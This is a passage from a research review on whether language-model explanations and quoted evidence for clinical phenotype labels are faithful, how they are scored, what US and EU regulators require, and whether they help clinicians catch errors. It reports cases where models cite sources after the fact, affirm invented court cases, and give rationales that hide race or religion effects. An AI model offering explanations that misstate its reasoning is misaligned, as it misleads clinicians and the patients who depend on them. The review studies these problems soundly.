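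This argument works best when the quotation is enough to establish the answer, as when a trusted source states that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. Praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to tell whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. With a threshold of 500 mL, "Vaginal delivery. EBL 700 mL" is close to the Einstein example, while "Suboxone", offered as evidence of opioid use disorder, is closer to the film review.

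Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug a model or judge whether it will work on new cases.

### The case for requiring it

Wallat and colleagues argue that a cited document can support a model's answer even if the model didn't use it to reach that answer. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then picked a document that matched. The output is the same either way, so readers may trust the model more than they should. Wallat and colleagues add that medical documents can be too complex for a simple check of the citation, which makes it more important to know how the model used them.

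Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planted-words test of Wallat and colleagues with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got rates well below the original 57%. After they altered a relevant passage that the model hadn't previously cited, the model cited it for 9% to 15% of its claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also scored every claim, whereas Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original statement, so the results aren't directly comparable.

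In one case, the model correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for its answer that he played the Joker. After the researchers copied four words of that answer into the plot of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the plot instead. A careful reader would catch this, because the plot doesn't support the answer. The test therefore can't show how often a model chooses a source by matching words when the source does support the answer, as in the Berlin example.

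*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that self-explanations are "outputs like any other", because a model can't inspect the process that produced its answer. Sarkar worries that they can give users false confidence. For example, the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing invented court cases had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were.

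This is a good reason not to give a model's account of itself special authority, but the account can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than other models' explanations did. Sarkar also thinks that such explanations can help people evaluate an output, provided that the software warns users what they are. A quotation that software has found in the note, such as "EBL 700 mL", is also evidence because a clinician wrote it, regardless of why the model selected it.

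*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis as arguments for the doctor to evaluate. But the paper also holds that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and calls usefulness a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. Requiring faithfulness seems too strict for a single label, because a doctor can act on a recorded blood loss of 700 mL regardless of why the model quoted it. The requirement makes more sense for decisions about the model, such as whether to rewrite its prompt or use it at another hospital.

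### Internal and external faithfulness

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) distinguishes internal from external faithfulness. Internal faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer. An explanation is externally faithful to the extent that its correctness indicates whether the answer is correct. If a model's quotations are usually good when its labels are right and bad when its labels are wrong, readers can use the quotations to find errors without knowing how the model works.

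They illustrate this with a content moderation model that removes a comment as a personal attack, although the writer had only used a mild swear word to praise some barbecue. A free-text explanation that the comment contains an insulting word sounds reasonable, but quoting the whole sentence shows the mistake.

Elbakian and Carton tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the correct evidence. The test was few-shot, with two worked examples per label in the prompts. The table gives F1 scores for how well the models' quotations matched the human-marked evidence.

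| Task | GPT-4, right labels | GPT-4, wrong labels | Gemini, right labels | Gemini, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Scientific claims | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Treatment comparisons in trial reports | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Health claims | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

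The scoring probably explains part of the large gaps on scientific claims and personal attacks. Annotators marked evidence only in comments that were attacks, so anything a model quoted from a harmless comment counted as wrong. GPT-4's quotations for wrong labels on the personal attacks task had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.18, as one would expect if most of the errors were harmless comments labelled as attacks. In that case, a low score mostly reflects the wrong label and doesn't show that a reader could detect the error from the quotation.

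On health claims, the quotations matched the human evidence about equally badly whether the label was right or wrong, so a hospital can't assume that clinicians will be able to use bad quotations to spot wrong labels for every phenotype.

### Four cases

The two positions lead to different advice only in some situations. This table compares what one clinician can find with what researchers can find by testing many patients' notes.

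| Case | One clinician with one note | Tests across many patients |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, sufficient quotation, different cause | Can confirm the label, but can't find the cause | Can find the cause by editing notes |
| Wrong label, revealing quotation | Can find the error | Can measure how common it is |
| Contrary evidence left out | Can find it by reading beyond the quotation | Can measure how common it is |
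| Hidden influence of race or a note template | Can't find it | Can find it by changing only that detail |

### A right label with the wrong cause

In the opening example, the clinician loses nothing by accepting the label. The risk is to other patients.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 births involve a haemorrhage, and staff give methylergonovine to 90 of those women and to 10 of the others. A model that relies only on the drug flags 100 births and is right about 90. For each of those 90, it can quote a blood loss above the threshold, and a clinician would be right to accept the quotation. The hospital then starts giving the drug preventively, and 300 women without a haemorrhage receive it. The model now flags 390 births, still only 90 of them correctly. Its precision has fallen from 90% to 23%, and checking the 90 quotations would not have revealed this risk.

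A clinician who checked every flagged birth could still reject the 300 false alarms, because the notes for those births record a smaller blood loss. But the model would also miss the 10 haemorrhages that staff treated without the drug, and the clinician would have no quotation to check for those.

### A wrong label that the quotation exposes

Suppose a note records a blood loss of 200 mL, but the model reports a haemorrhage and quotes "Hx of PPH with first delivery". The clinician can see from the quotation that the haemorrhage happened at an earlier birth, and can find the error whether or not that phrase led the model to its answer.

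A bad quotation doesn't prove that the label is wrong, though. If the note recorded 700 mL, the label would be correct even with the same quotation. Similarly, a drawn path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that a maze has no solution. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because its explanation is bad. People who avoid this mistake still have to solve the problem themselves, so the explanation saves them no time.

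The cause of the label does matter to anyone trying to fix the model. An instruction to ignore earlier births might help if the model relied on the old haemorrhage, but if it relied on the drug, the instruction would probably change only the quotation.

### Contrary evidence left out

Suppose a note says "EBL 700 mL" and, further down, "Measured loss 350 mL". If a model quotes only the estimate, the quotation is genuine and meets the definition when read alone. It may even be faithful, because the model may have relied on the estimate and ignored the measurement. But the label is justified only if the quotation is still sufficient after the clinician has considered the rest of the note.

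Missing evidence was a common source of error in the health-claims task. In 40 of the 55 cases that GPT-4 labeled wrongly, its quotations had missed much of the human-marked evidence, and it gave the right label when Elbakian and Carton supplied that evidence. The same was true of 24 of Gemini's 54 wrong labels. Some labels might have changed on a second run anyway, but the pattern suggests that the models could often interpret the evidence they had failed to find.

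A clinician can find the measured loss by reading a short note in full. In a record of several hundred notes, someone has to search for contrary evidence or ask a model for evidence both for and against the label.

### An influence that no quotation mentions

In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on a task close to phenotyping. Models had to identify social circumstances, such as unemployment or a lack of transport, in invented clinical sentences. Adding words about race, ethnicity or gender changed ChatGPT's labels for 21.5% of the sentences, compared with 14.3% for models the researchers had trained on the task.

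Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the added words. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, without changing anything, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They also show that, for a yes/no decision,

expected rate of changed answers = average rate of change on identical reruns + δ²,

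where the average is over the two versions of the case, and δ is the difference between their probabilities of "yes". A real effect can therefore be almost invisible in the overall rate. Suppose that changing the stated race raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 for every patient. Identical reruns would disagree 50% of the time for one version and 48% for the other, an average of 49%. Comparing the two versions gives 50%, only one point more. But among 1,000 patients, about 300 answers would change from "no" to "yes" and 200 from "yes" to "no", an imbalance far too large to be chance. One patient's changed label proves nothing, while the direction of the changes across many patients can reveal the effect.

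Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this kind of test on job, loan and university applications. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave them a minority religion. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. For one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model called the applicant's debt a decisive problem in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who read only one application.

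They also found that the formality of the writing influenced some decisions. A hospital's note template might affect phenotyping in a similar way. Researchers could test this by putting the same facts into different templates and comparing the labels.

The evidence on race comes partly from real notes. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature inside two small Gemma 2 models that was associated with Black patients. They amplified it while the models read summaries of 500 hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other, but none of the models' reasoning mentioned race. Amplifying a feature associated with white patients had little effect.

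This intervention was artificially strong. The effects were smaller when Ahsan and Wallace wrote the patient's race into the notes and asked the model about the risk of a condition. If the probability of "yes" was 50% when the note said "white", the average shift would raise it to about 54% for cocaine abuse and 62% for uterine fibroids when the note said "African-American". Leaving race out of notes may not solve the problem, because the internal feature partly predicted patients' race even though only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

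Checking every quotation could leave such a bias in place. Suppose two groups each contain 100 patients whose notes give equally good evidence of opioid use disorder, and the model labels 90 patients in the first group and 70 in the second as having it. All 160 quotations would pass a support check, and each label would be justified. Researchers using those labels would still wrongly conclude that the disorder was more common in the first group.

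### One label or the next thousand

Hiding demographic influences may not be the most common way explanations mislead. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested predictions of people's income, badly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the altered details about a person included education, but no more common when they included race, sex or age. Across all its tasks, explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about a model's behaviour by 4 to 11 percentage points, which is far too little to replace testing the model on other inputs.

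A clinician needs a genuine quotation that meets the definition and that nothing else in the record contradicts to accept one label, but the quotation doesn't have to be faithful. A hospital that wants to predict how the model will label other patients needs the model's error rates on similar patients, including those it labels negative, and tests that change one detail at a time across many notes.

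## How are explanations scored, and what do regulators ask for?

Researchers often score quoted evidence by comparing it with passages that experts marked in the same notes. This measures plausibility. American regulators instead ask whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation without relying on the software.

### Counting the overlap

Suppose the threshold for haemorrhage is 500 mL, and an obstetrician reads this invented birth note: "Vaginal delivery. EBL 700 mL. Hx of PPH with first delivery. Methergine given." The obstetrician marks "Vaginal delivery" and "EBL 700 mL" as evidence.

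Exact-span matching gives credit only for a quotation that starts and ends where a marked passage does. Word-level matching counts the words the quotation shares with the marked passages, either requiring them to be at the same position in the note or ignoring position. The table shows F1 for all three versions.

| Model's quotation | Exact span F1 | Word F1, same position | Word F1, any position |
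|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaginal delivery. EBL 700 mL" | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "EBL 700 mL" | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "EBL 700 mL. Hx of PPH with first delivery" | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| "Methergine given" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top quotation contains everything the obstetrician marked, but it gets no credit for exact spans because the model joined two passages into one. The third quotation includes a haemorrhage from an earlier birth. Its score rises when the scoring ignores position, because the word "delivery" in the patient's history matches the one in "Vaginal delivery".

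Ignoring position is still useful because notes repeat information. A model that quotes the second mention of "hypertension" shouldn't lose credit just because the expert marked only the first. But none of these measures accounts for meaning, so at word level a quotation that drops a "no" loses credit for only one word.

### Evidence for diagnosis codes

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, from the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026, applied these measures to ICD coding. The researchers built a dataset, RD-IV-10, from 150 discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. A medical graduate read each summary with the codes the hospital had assigned and marked the passages that supported each code. This produced 5,391 annotations, about 2.4 per code.

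The researchers then scored evidence from five sources: three general language models, an existing set of annotations that linked phrases in the notes to standard medical terms, and PLM-ICD, a model trained to assign codes. For PLM-ICD, they highlighted the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights for each code. They compared all five sources on the 64 summaries that had the linked terms. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

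| Source of evidence | Exact span | Span, any position | Word, same position | Word, any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.6 | 24.1 | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.6 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 26.0 |
| Linked medical terms | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| PLM-ICD's attention | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 8.8 |

On the most lenient word-level measure, Gemini 2 Flash quoted 62% of the words the annotator marked, but only 27% of the words it quoted were ones the annotator marked.

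PLM-ICD's 8.8% was the best result for attention, ahead of two older coding models, but the fixed length of 200 tokens made a good score impossible. On the lenient measure, PLM-ICD's highlights contained 120,777 tokens and the annotator's passages 10,269, so F1 would have been only about 16% even if the highlights had covered every marked token. With 50 tokens per code, on summaries with at least one of the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD scored 12.0% and Gemini 2 Flash 31.4%. Gemini's evidence was still much more plausible, but the gap was smaller.

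PLM-ICD's highlights had low plausibility but contained much of the information it needed to predict codes. When the researchers gave the model only its 200 most-attended tokens, its precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. The researchers nevertheless describe these highlights as randomly distributed and lacking meaningful explainability.

The study can't make the same comparison for Gemini, because Gemini didn't choose the codes. Gemini received the note, one code and the code's description, with a prompt to find related passages. Its quotations therefore can't show why PLM-ICD, or a human coder, chose that code. The prompt also gave Gemini no option to say that nothing in the note supported the code, so Gemini might well have quoted something even when the code was wrong.

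The scores also don't measure how accurately Gemini copied passages from the note. The prompt included three instructions to keep the passages unchanged, but Gemini still sometimes altered them. Software replaced each altered quotation with the most similar passage in the note, or discarded it if the two had too few words in common.

The researchers also trained a smaller model on Gemini's quotations from 5,000 summaries. It scored higher than Gemini on exact spans, 26.5% to 18.2%, probably because it marked repeated mentions more consistently. But this more plausible evidence came with less accurate code assignment, with a macro-F1 of 53.5% against 61.1% for PLM-ICD.

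### When good evidence counts as wrong

Overlap scores count every quoted passage that the annotator didn't mark as a mistake. If a note contains three equally good passages of the same length and the annotator marks only one, a model that quotes all three has a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. A model that quotes only one of the unmarked passages scores zero.

This is a serious problem with MDACE, a dataset that Cheng, Jafari and colleagues released in 2023. It has 4,992 annotations on 354 sets of codes, or about 1.2 per code. In one summary, the only evidence marked for long-term use of drugs that prevent clotting is "plavix 75mg", from the admission medication list. The discharge list gives the same drug by its generic name, clopidogrel. A model that quoted the discharge list would get no credit under exact-span scoring, although a clinician would accept the evidence. One passage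 can be enough to justify a bill, so annotation this sparse may suit coders and still be a poor standard for scoring explanations.

MDACE is also a problem for testing coding models because its coders assigned codes from scratch, and on average these overlapped with only 37% of the original ones. PLM-ICD, which was trained on the original codes, had a precision of 78.0% for its top eight codes when scored against the original codes and 55.3% when scored against MDACE's.

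RD-IV-10 has about twice as many annotations per code, but it probably misses valid evidence too. One annotator marked all 150 summaries, and a second, also with a medical degree, marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 of them. The second annotator marked 80% of the words that the first had marked, but the first marked only 44% of the words that the second had marked, so the first was more selective.

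Their agreement was 53.3% F1 on words and 31.6% on exact spans. Gemini's scores of 37.3% and 21.6% look much better compared with those figures than with 100%, although the two comparisons used different sets of notes and codes.

Some of the marks are also questionable. The annotator marked "aspirin" and "Plavix" as evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants such as warfarin. Both are antiplatelet drugs, which have a separate ICD-10 code that the same study uses in another example. A model that correctly left out the two drugs would score lower on recall.

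The annotator found no support for 199 of the 2,422 codes the hospital assigned. The study attributes this mostly to coding errors. Some of the codes may instead have come from parts of the record outside the discharge summary.

### What examples in the prompt teach

For the five most common codes, the researchers added the annotator's passages from five summaries to Gemini 2 Flash's prompt and tested the model on the remaining summaries. The table shows word-level F1 at any position, in percent.

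| Code | Summaries tested | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 55 | 32.2 | 66.4 |
| High blood lipids | 50 | 59.7 | 78.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 17 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Long-term use of anticoagulants | 17 | 43.3 | 54.8 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 11 | 34.8 | 56.2 |

The score for high blood pressure doubled, although Gemini found no more of the marked evidence. It quoted 152 words instead of 411, and the number matching the annotator's fell slightly, from 80 to 78. The examples were mostly short names such as "HTN", so Gemini apparently learned to quote only the name. A reviewer may prefer this, but the score would have risen even if some of the omitted text was useful.

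The examples for anticoagulants included aspirin and Plavix, so part of that improvement may come from the model learning the annotator's mistake. Before using examples, a hospital should check that the marked passages meet its own definition of the phenotype.

### Asking experts for a rating

Experts can also judge quotations directly, as the radiologists did in Ahsan and colleagues' study. In 2022, according to *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Kim, Deng and colleagues had annotators rate explanations for medical codes as "highly informative", "informative" or "irrelevant". A rater can accept any valid passage, which avoids the problem of sparse annotation. But every new model needs new ratings, whereas researchers can reuse a set of marked notes.

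Scores on a single scale may not show why raters disagree. For "Hx of PPH with first delivery", one obstetrician might choose "irrelevant" because the bleeding happened at an earlier birth, while another might choose "informative" because a previous haemorrhage raises the risk of a new one. They agree about the medicine but are answering different questions. A clearer question would be whether the quotation shows, under the written definition, that the patient had a haemorrhage at this birth.

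Raters also miss what the model left out, unless they read the whole record. A rater who hadn't seen "Measured loss 350 mL" further down would probably give "EBL 700 mL" the top rating. And a high rating can't show that the quotation influenced the model, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

### Frameworks for phenotyping studies

Pungitore, Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *PHEONA*, proposed a list of criteria for judging language models in phenotyping. Some concern resources, such as hardware and review time. The others concern the model:

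- how long it takes to write a usable prompt, and how fast the model responds
- whether the answers have the requested format and stay the same when someone repeats or rearranges the prompt
- how accurate the answers are, before and after experts review the apparent false positives
- how often the model makes false statements, and how serious they are

In PHEONA, a false statement counts as "major" if it affects the reasoning but not the answer ("the right decision made for the wrong reason"). This is the closest the framework comes to measuring faithfulness, but reviewers can only find such cases by looking for factual errors, so an explanation that gives true reasons the model didn't use would pass.

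The researchers tried the criteria on short entries from intensive care records, such as "O2 Admin Device: BiPAP/CPAP". Four open models judged whether each entry concerned breathing support or related drugs. On 100 random entries, each model's AUROC was 0.990 or 0.995, and it rose to 1.000 after reviewers checked the false positives. This kind of review can only raise a score, because nobody rechecks the answers that counted as correct. The reviewers found no false statements.

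In *SHREC*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2026) set out eight steps for building a phenotype with language models, from choosing the clinical outcome to evaluating the results. They also tested three of the models on the full set of entries. The best, Mistral Small, had an AUROC of 0.896, down from 0.990 on the sample. Only 572 of roughly 83,000 entries were on the experts' list of relevant ones, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one of these on average. The earlier result therefore barely tested whether the models missed relevant entries. Mistral selected 7,143 entries, and at least 92% of them weren't on the experts' list, though some may still have been relevant.

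The models then used the selected entries to phenotype 159,701 patients by the type and order of breathing support they received. Mistral found 90% of the patients whose only breathing support was a ventilator, but just 3% of those who moved to a ventilator after high-flow oxygen failed.

Pungitore and colleagues prompted for step-by-step reasoning but scored only the accuracy and speed of the answers. They acknowledge that such reasoning may be unfaithful and leave the question to future work. Neither framework has a criterion for evidence quotations, so a system could score well on both while attaching a useless quotation to every label.

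TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline, a checklist of what researchers should include when they publish studies of language models in health care. A complete report makes a study easier to assess, but it doesn't improve the model's explanations.

### When phenotyping software is a medical device in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosing or treating patients. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The current guidance on this exemption, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

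1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or discharge summaries.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A phenotyping model that reads discharge summaries would usually meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because the FDA doesn't count a single specific diagnosis as a recommendation. However, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that suggests a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, and leaves the final decision to the professional.

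For the fourth condition, the guidance recommends much more than a quotation. The software or its labelling should state in plain language who should use it and for which patients, what information it needs, how the developers built it, and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the input. In the invented search for pulmonary hypertension, that would include the 14 scanned letters the software couldn't read. The FDA also advises against overloading users with information. These are recommendations, so developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

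The guidance doesn't mention faithfulness, but one of its examples, read literally, requires a causal explanation. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, includes a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program fails the fourth condition partly because users can't learn the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A quotation of the blood loss would not meet this requirement if the model had relied on the drug. But the guidance doesn't describe any test of whether the variables shown to the user are the ones that influenced the recommendation. It also says that showing how a patient's data match a guideline's criteria will help users understand a recommendation, and a quotation can show this even if it is unfaithful.

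The FDA also considers that professionals who must act urgently are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and are more likely to over-rely on the software. It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, however well its basis is explained.

The same haemorrhage phenotype could fall into either category under the guidance. The guidance doesn't discuss research cohorts or this phenotype, so the table applies the guidance's reasoning to invented cases.

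| Use of the phenotype | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A researcher counts haemorrhages in old records | Not a device, because nobody uses the labels to diagnose or treat a patient |
| A hospital calculates its haemorrhage rate | Probably not a device |
| A doctor sees the label and its basis before a routine check-up | Exempt if it meets all four conditions; otherwise the FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules |
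| Staff receive an alarm while a patient may be bleeding | Device, because the decision is urgent |
| The patient receives the result directly, as advice about treatment | Device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals |

A separate exemption may apply to the hospital's haemorrhage rate. In the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) list software for administrative support of a health care facility among the other kinds of software that Congress excluded.

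The status of research software depends on its intended use, so that status can change. If a hospital starts showing a study's opioid use disorder labels to doctors who are deciding on treatment, the software has a new purpose, and the hospital would need to consider the four conditions.

### European duties and dates

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output (Article 13) and to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Neither article sets a minimum score for explanations. The Act doesn't cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a phenotyping tool made only for a study would normally be exempt.

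A tool that doctors use for diagnosis is more likely to be covered. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that medical devices with AI must meet both the high-risk requirements and the EU's medical device rules. The main exception may be some low-risk devices whose makers can certify them without an outside body. Industry groups had asked for a single set of rules under medical device law, but the final agreement in May 2026 didn't adopt this.

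The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The duties for medical devices could also become narrower. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission will be able to limit the Act's application where a sector's rules already contain similar requirements for AI.

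## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong decisions?

The American exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation won't depend on the software. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers a mix of right and wrong decisions, showing explanations to only some of them, and comparing which decisions each group accepts.

An explanation helps if it leads reviewers to accept more of the right decisions, reject more of the wrong ones, or do equally well in less time. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong decision because the software made it, and the tendency to do this is often called automation bias. A high plausibility score can't rule out over-reliance, because a convincing explanation may persuade reviewers whether or not the decision is right.

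Suppose reviewers check 1,000 haemorrhage labels, of which 100 are wrong, and reverse every label they reject. These figures are invented:

| | Accepted with the label alone | Accepted with a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right labels | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 wrong labels | 30 (30%) | 50 (50%) |

The quotations raise final accuracy from 79.0% to 90.5%, but clinicians also accept more wrong labels (50 instead of 30). A hospital calculating its haemorrhage rate might welcome that trade-off, but it would be harder to accept if the label were opioid use disorder and doctors could see it in the patient's record. The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model is wrong. If half of the labels were wrong and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the quotations would lower accuracy from 75.0% to 72.5%.

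### Heat maps and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of this question in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, judging whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with explanations, which were highlights on images, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

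In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It was 11.3 points below baseline when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not reduce this harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights showed the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have treated this as a reason to distrust the prediction, but the highlights didn't restore their accuracy.

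Quotations might work better than highlights, because a quotation such as "Hx of PPH with first delivery" states a fact that the clinician can compare with the definition. A highlight only marks a region of an image, so the clinician has to guess what the model inferred from it. But highlights can expose a model's shortcut, as they did here, and a language model that used the same shortcut could hide it by quoting other text.

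Highlights also added little in a study of brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a highlight. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the highlight added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

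### Good reasons for wrong decisions

Free-text rationales resemble quotations more than image highlights do. In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read the notes of patients with diabetes and decide whether they met 13 entry criteria for an imaginary trial. Two clinicians then rated how accurately 486 of its rationales matched the patients' records.

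| Clinicians' rating of the rationale | When GPT-4's decision was right | When GPT-4's decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 67% |
| Partly correct | 8% | 8% |
| Incorrect | 3% | 25% |

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for 97% of its correct decisions and 75% of its incorrect ones. Both figures include partly correct rationales.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. Based on these ratings, a reviewer who rejected every decision with an incorrect rationale would catch 25 of the 100 errors and throw out 27 of the 900 right decisions. Of the remaining decisions, 868 would have a fully correct rationale, and 67 of those (7.7%) would still be wrong. A fully correct rationale is therefore only slight reassurance, since it lowers the chance of error from 10% to 7.7%. An incorrect rationale is a much stronger warning, because about half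 of the decisions that have one would be wrong.

A rationale can match the record and still fail to justify the decision. For example, a recorded blood loss of 700 mL doesn't support a label of haemorrhage when the threshold is 1,000 mL. The most common errors the clinicians noted included outdated drugs and test results, taken from records that listed several. Checking only that a quotation appears in the record would miss both kinds of error, so the reviewer also needs the definition and the later notes.

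Some of the decisions scored as wrong may have been right. Wornow and colleagues suggest that the reference labels contained errors, or that clinicians could reasonably disagree about some patients. The two experts who produced the labels had a kappa of only 0.54. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) describes a few diagnoses that a model found and human annotators missed. If many of GPT-4's apparent errors were of this kind, its rationales were less misleading than they appear in the table.

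These clinicians rated the reasons, as did the reviewers who read GPT-5.2's evidence in the multiple sclerosis study. Neither study measured whether seeing the reasons helped anyone reject a wrong decision.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that measured the decisions of 44 doctors in Pakistan as they diagnosed six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors and planted errors in the advice offered to them on three of the six cases.

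NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI advice. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

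Training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect the doctors from bad advice. But the trial had no group that worked without the model, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice on those three cases rather than harm from bad advice. The trial also didn't compare advice with and without supporting evidence.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other trials, which had mixed results. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with GPT-4 in a 2025 trial scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but the doctor and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. If the doctors had caught many of the AI's errors and added few of their own, they should have done better than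 it did.

*AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, which is an improvement only when the diagnosis is right. The explanations had this effect even though they contained a nontrivial number of errors.

### When a cited passage looks convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues examined right and wrong advice separately. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. In their study, 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctor chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and cited passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

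The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse.

The table covers the decisions where the doctor and CORA started out on opposite sides, one right and the other wrong.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
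| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Doctors were much more likely to follow CORA when a passage seemed to support its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. This was sensible on average, since on the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive passage and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But relying on apparent support gave doctors little protection when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without establishing the answer.

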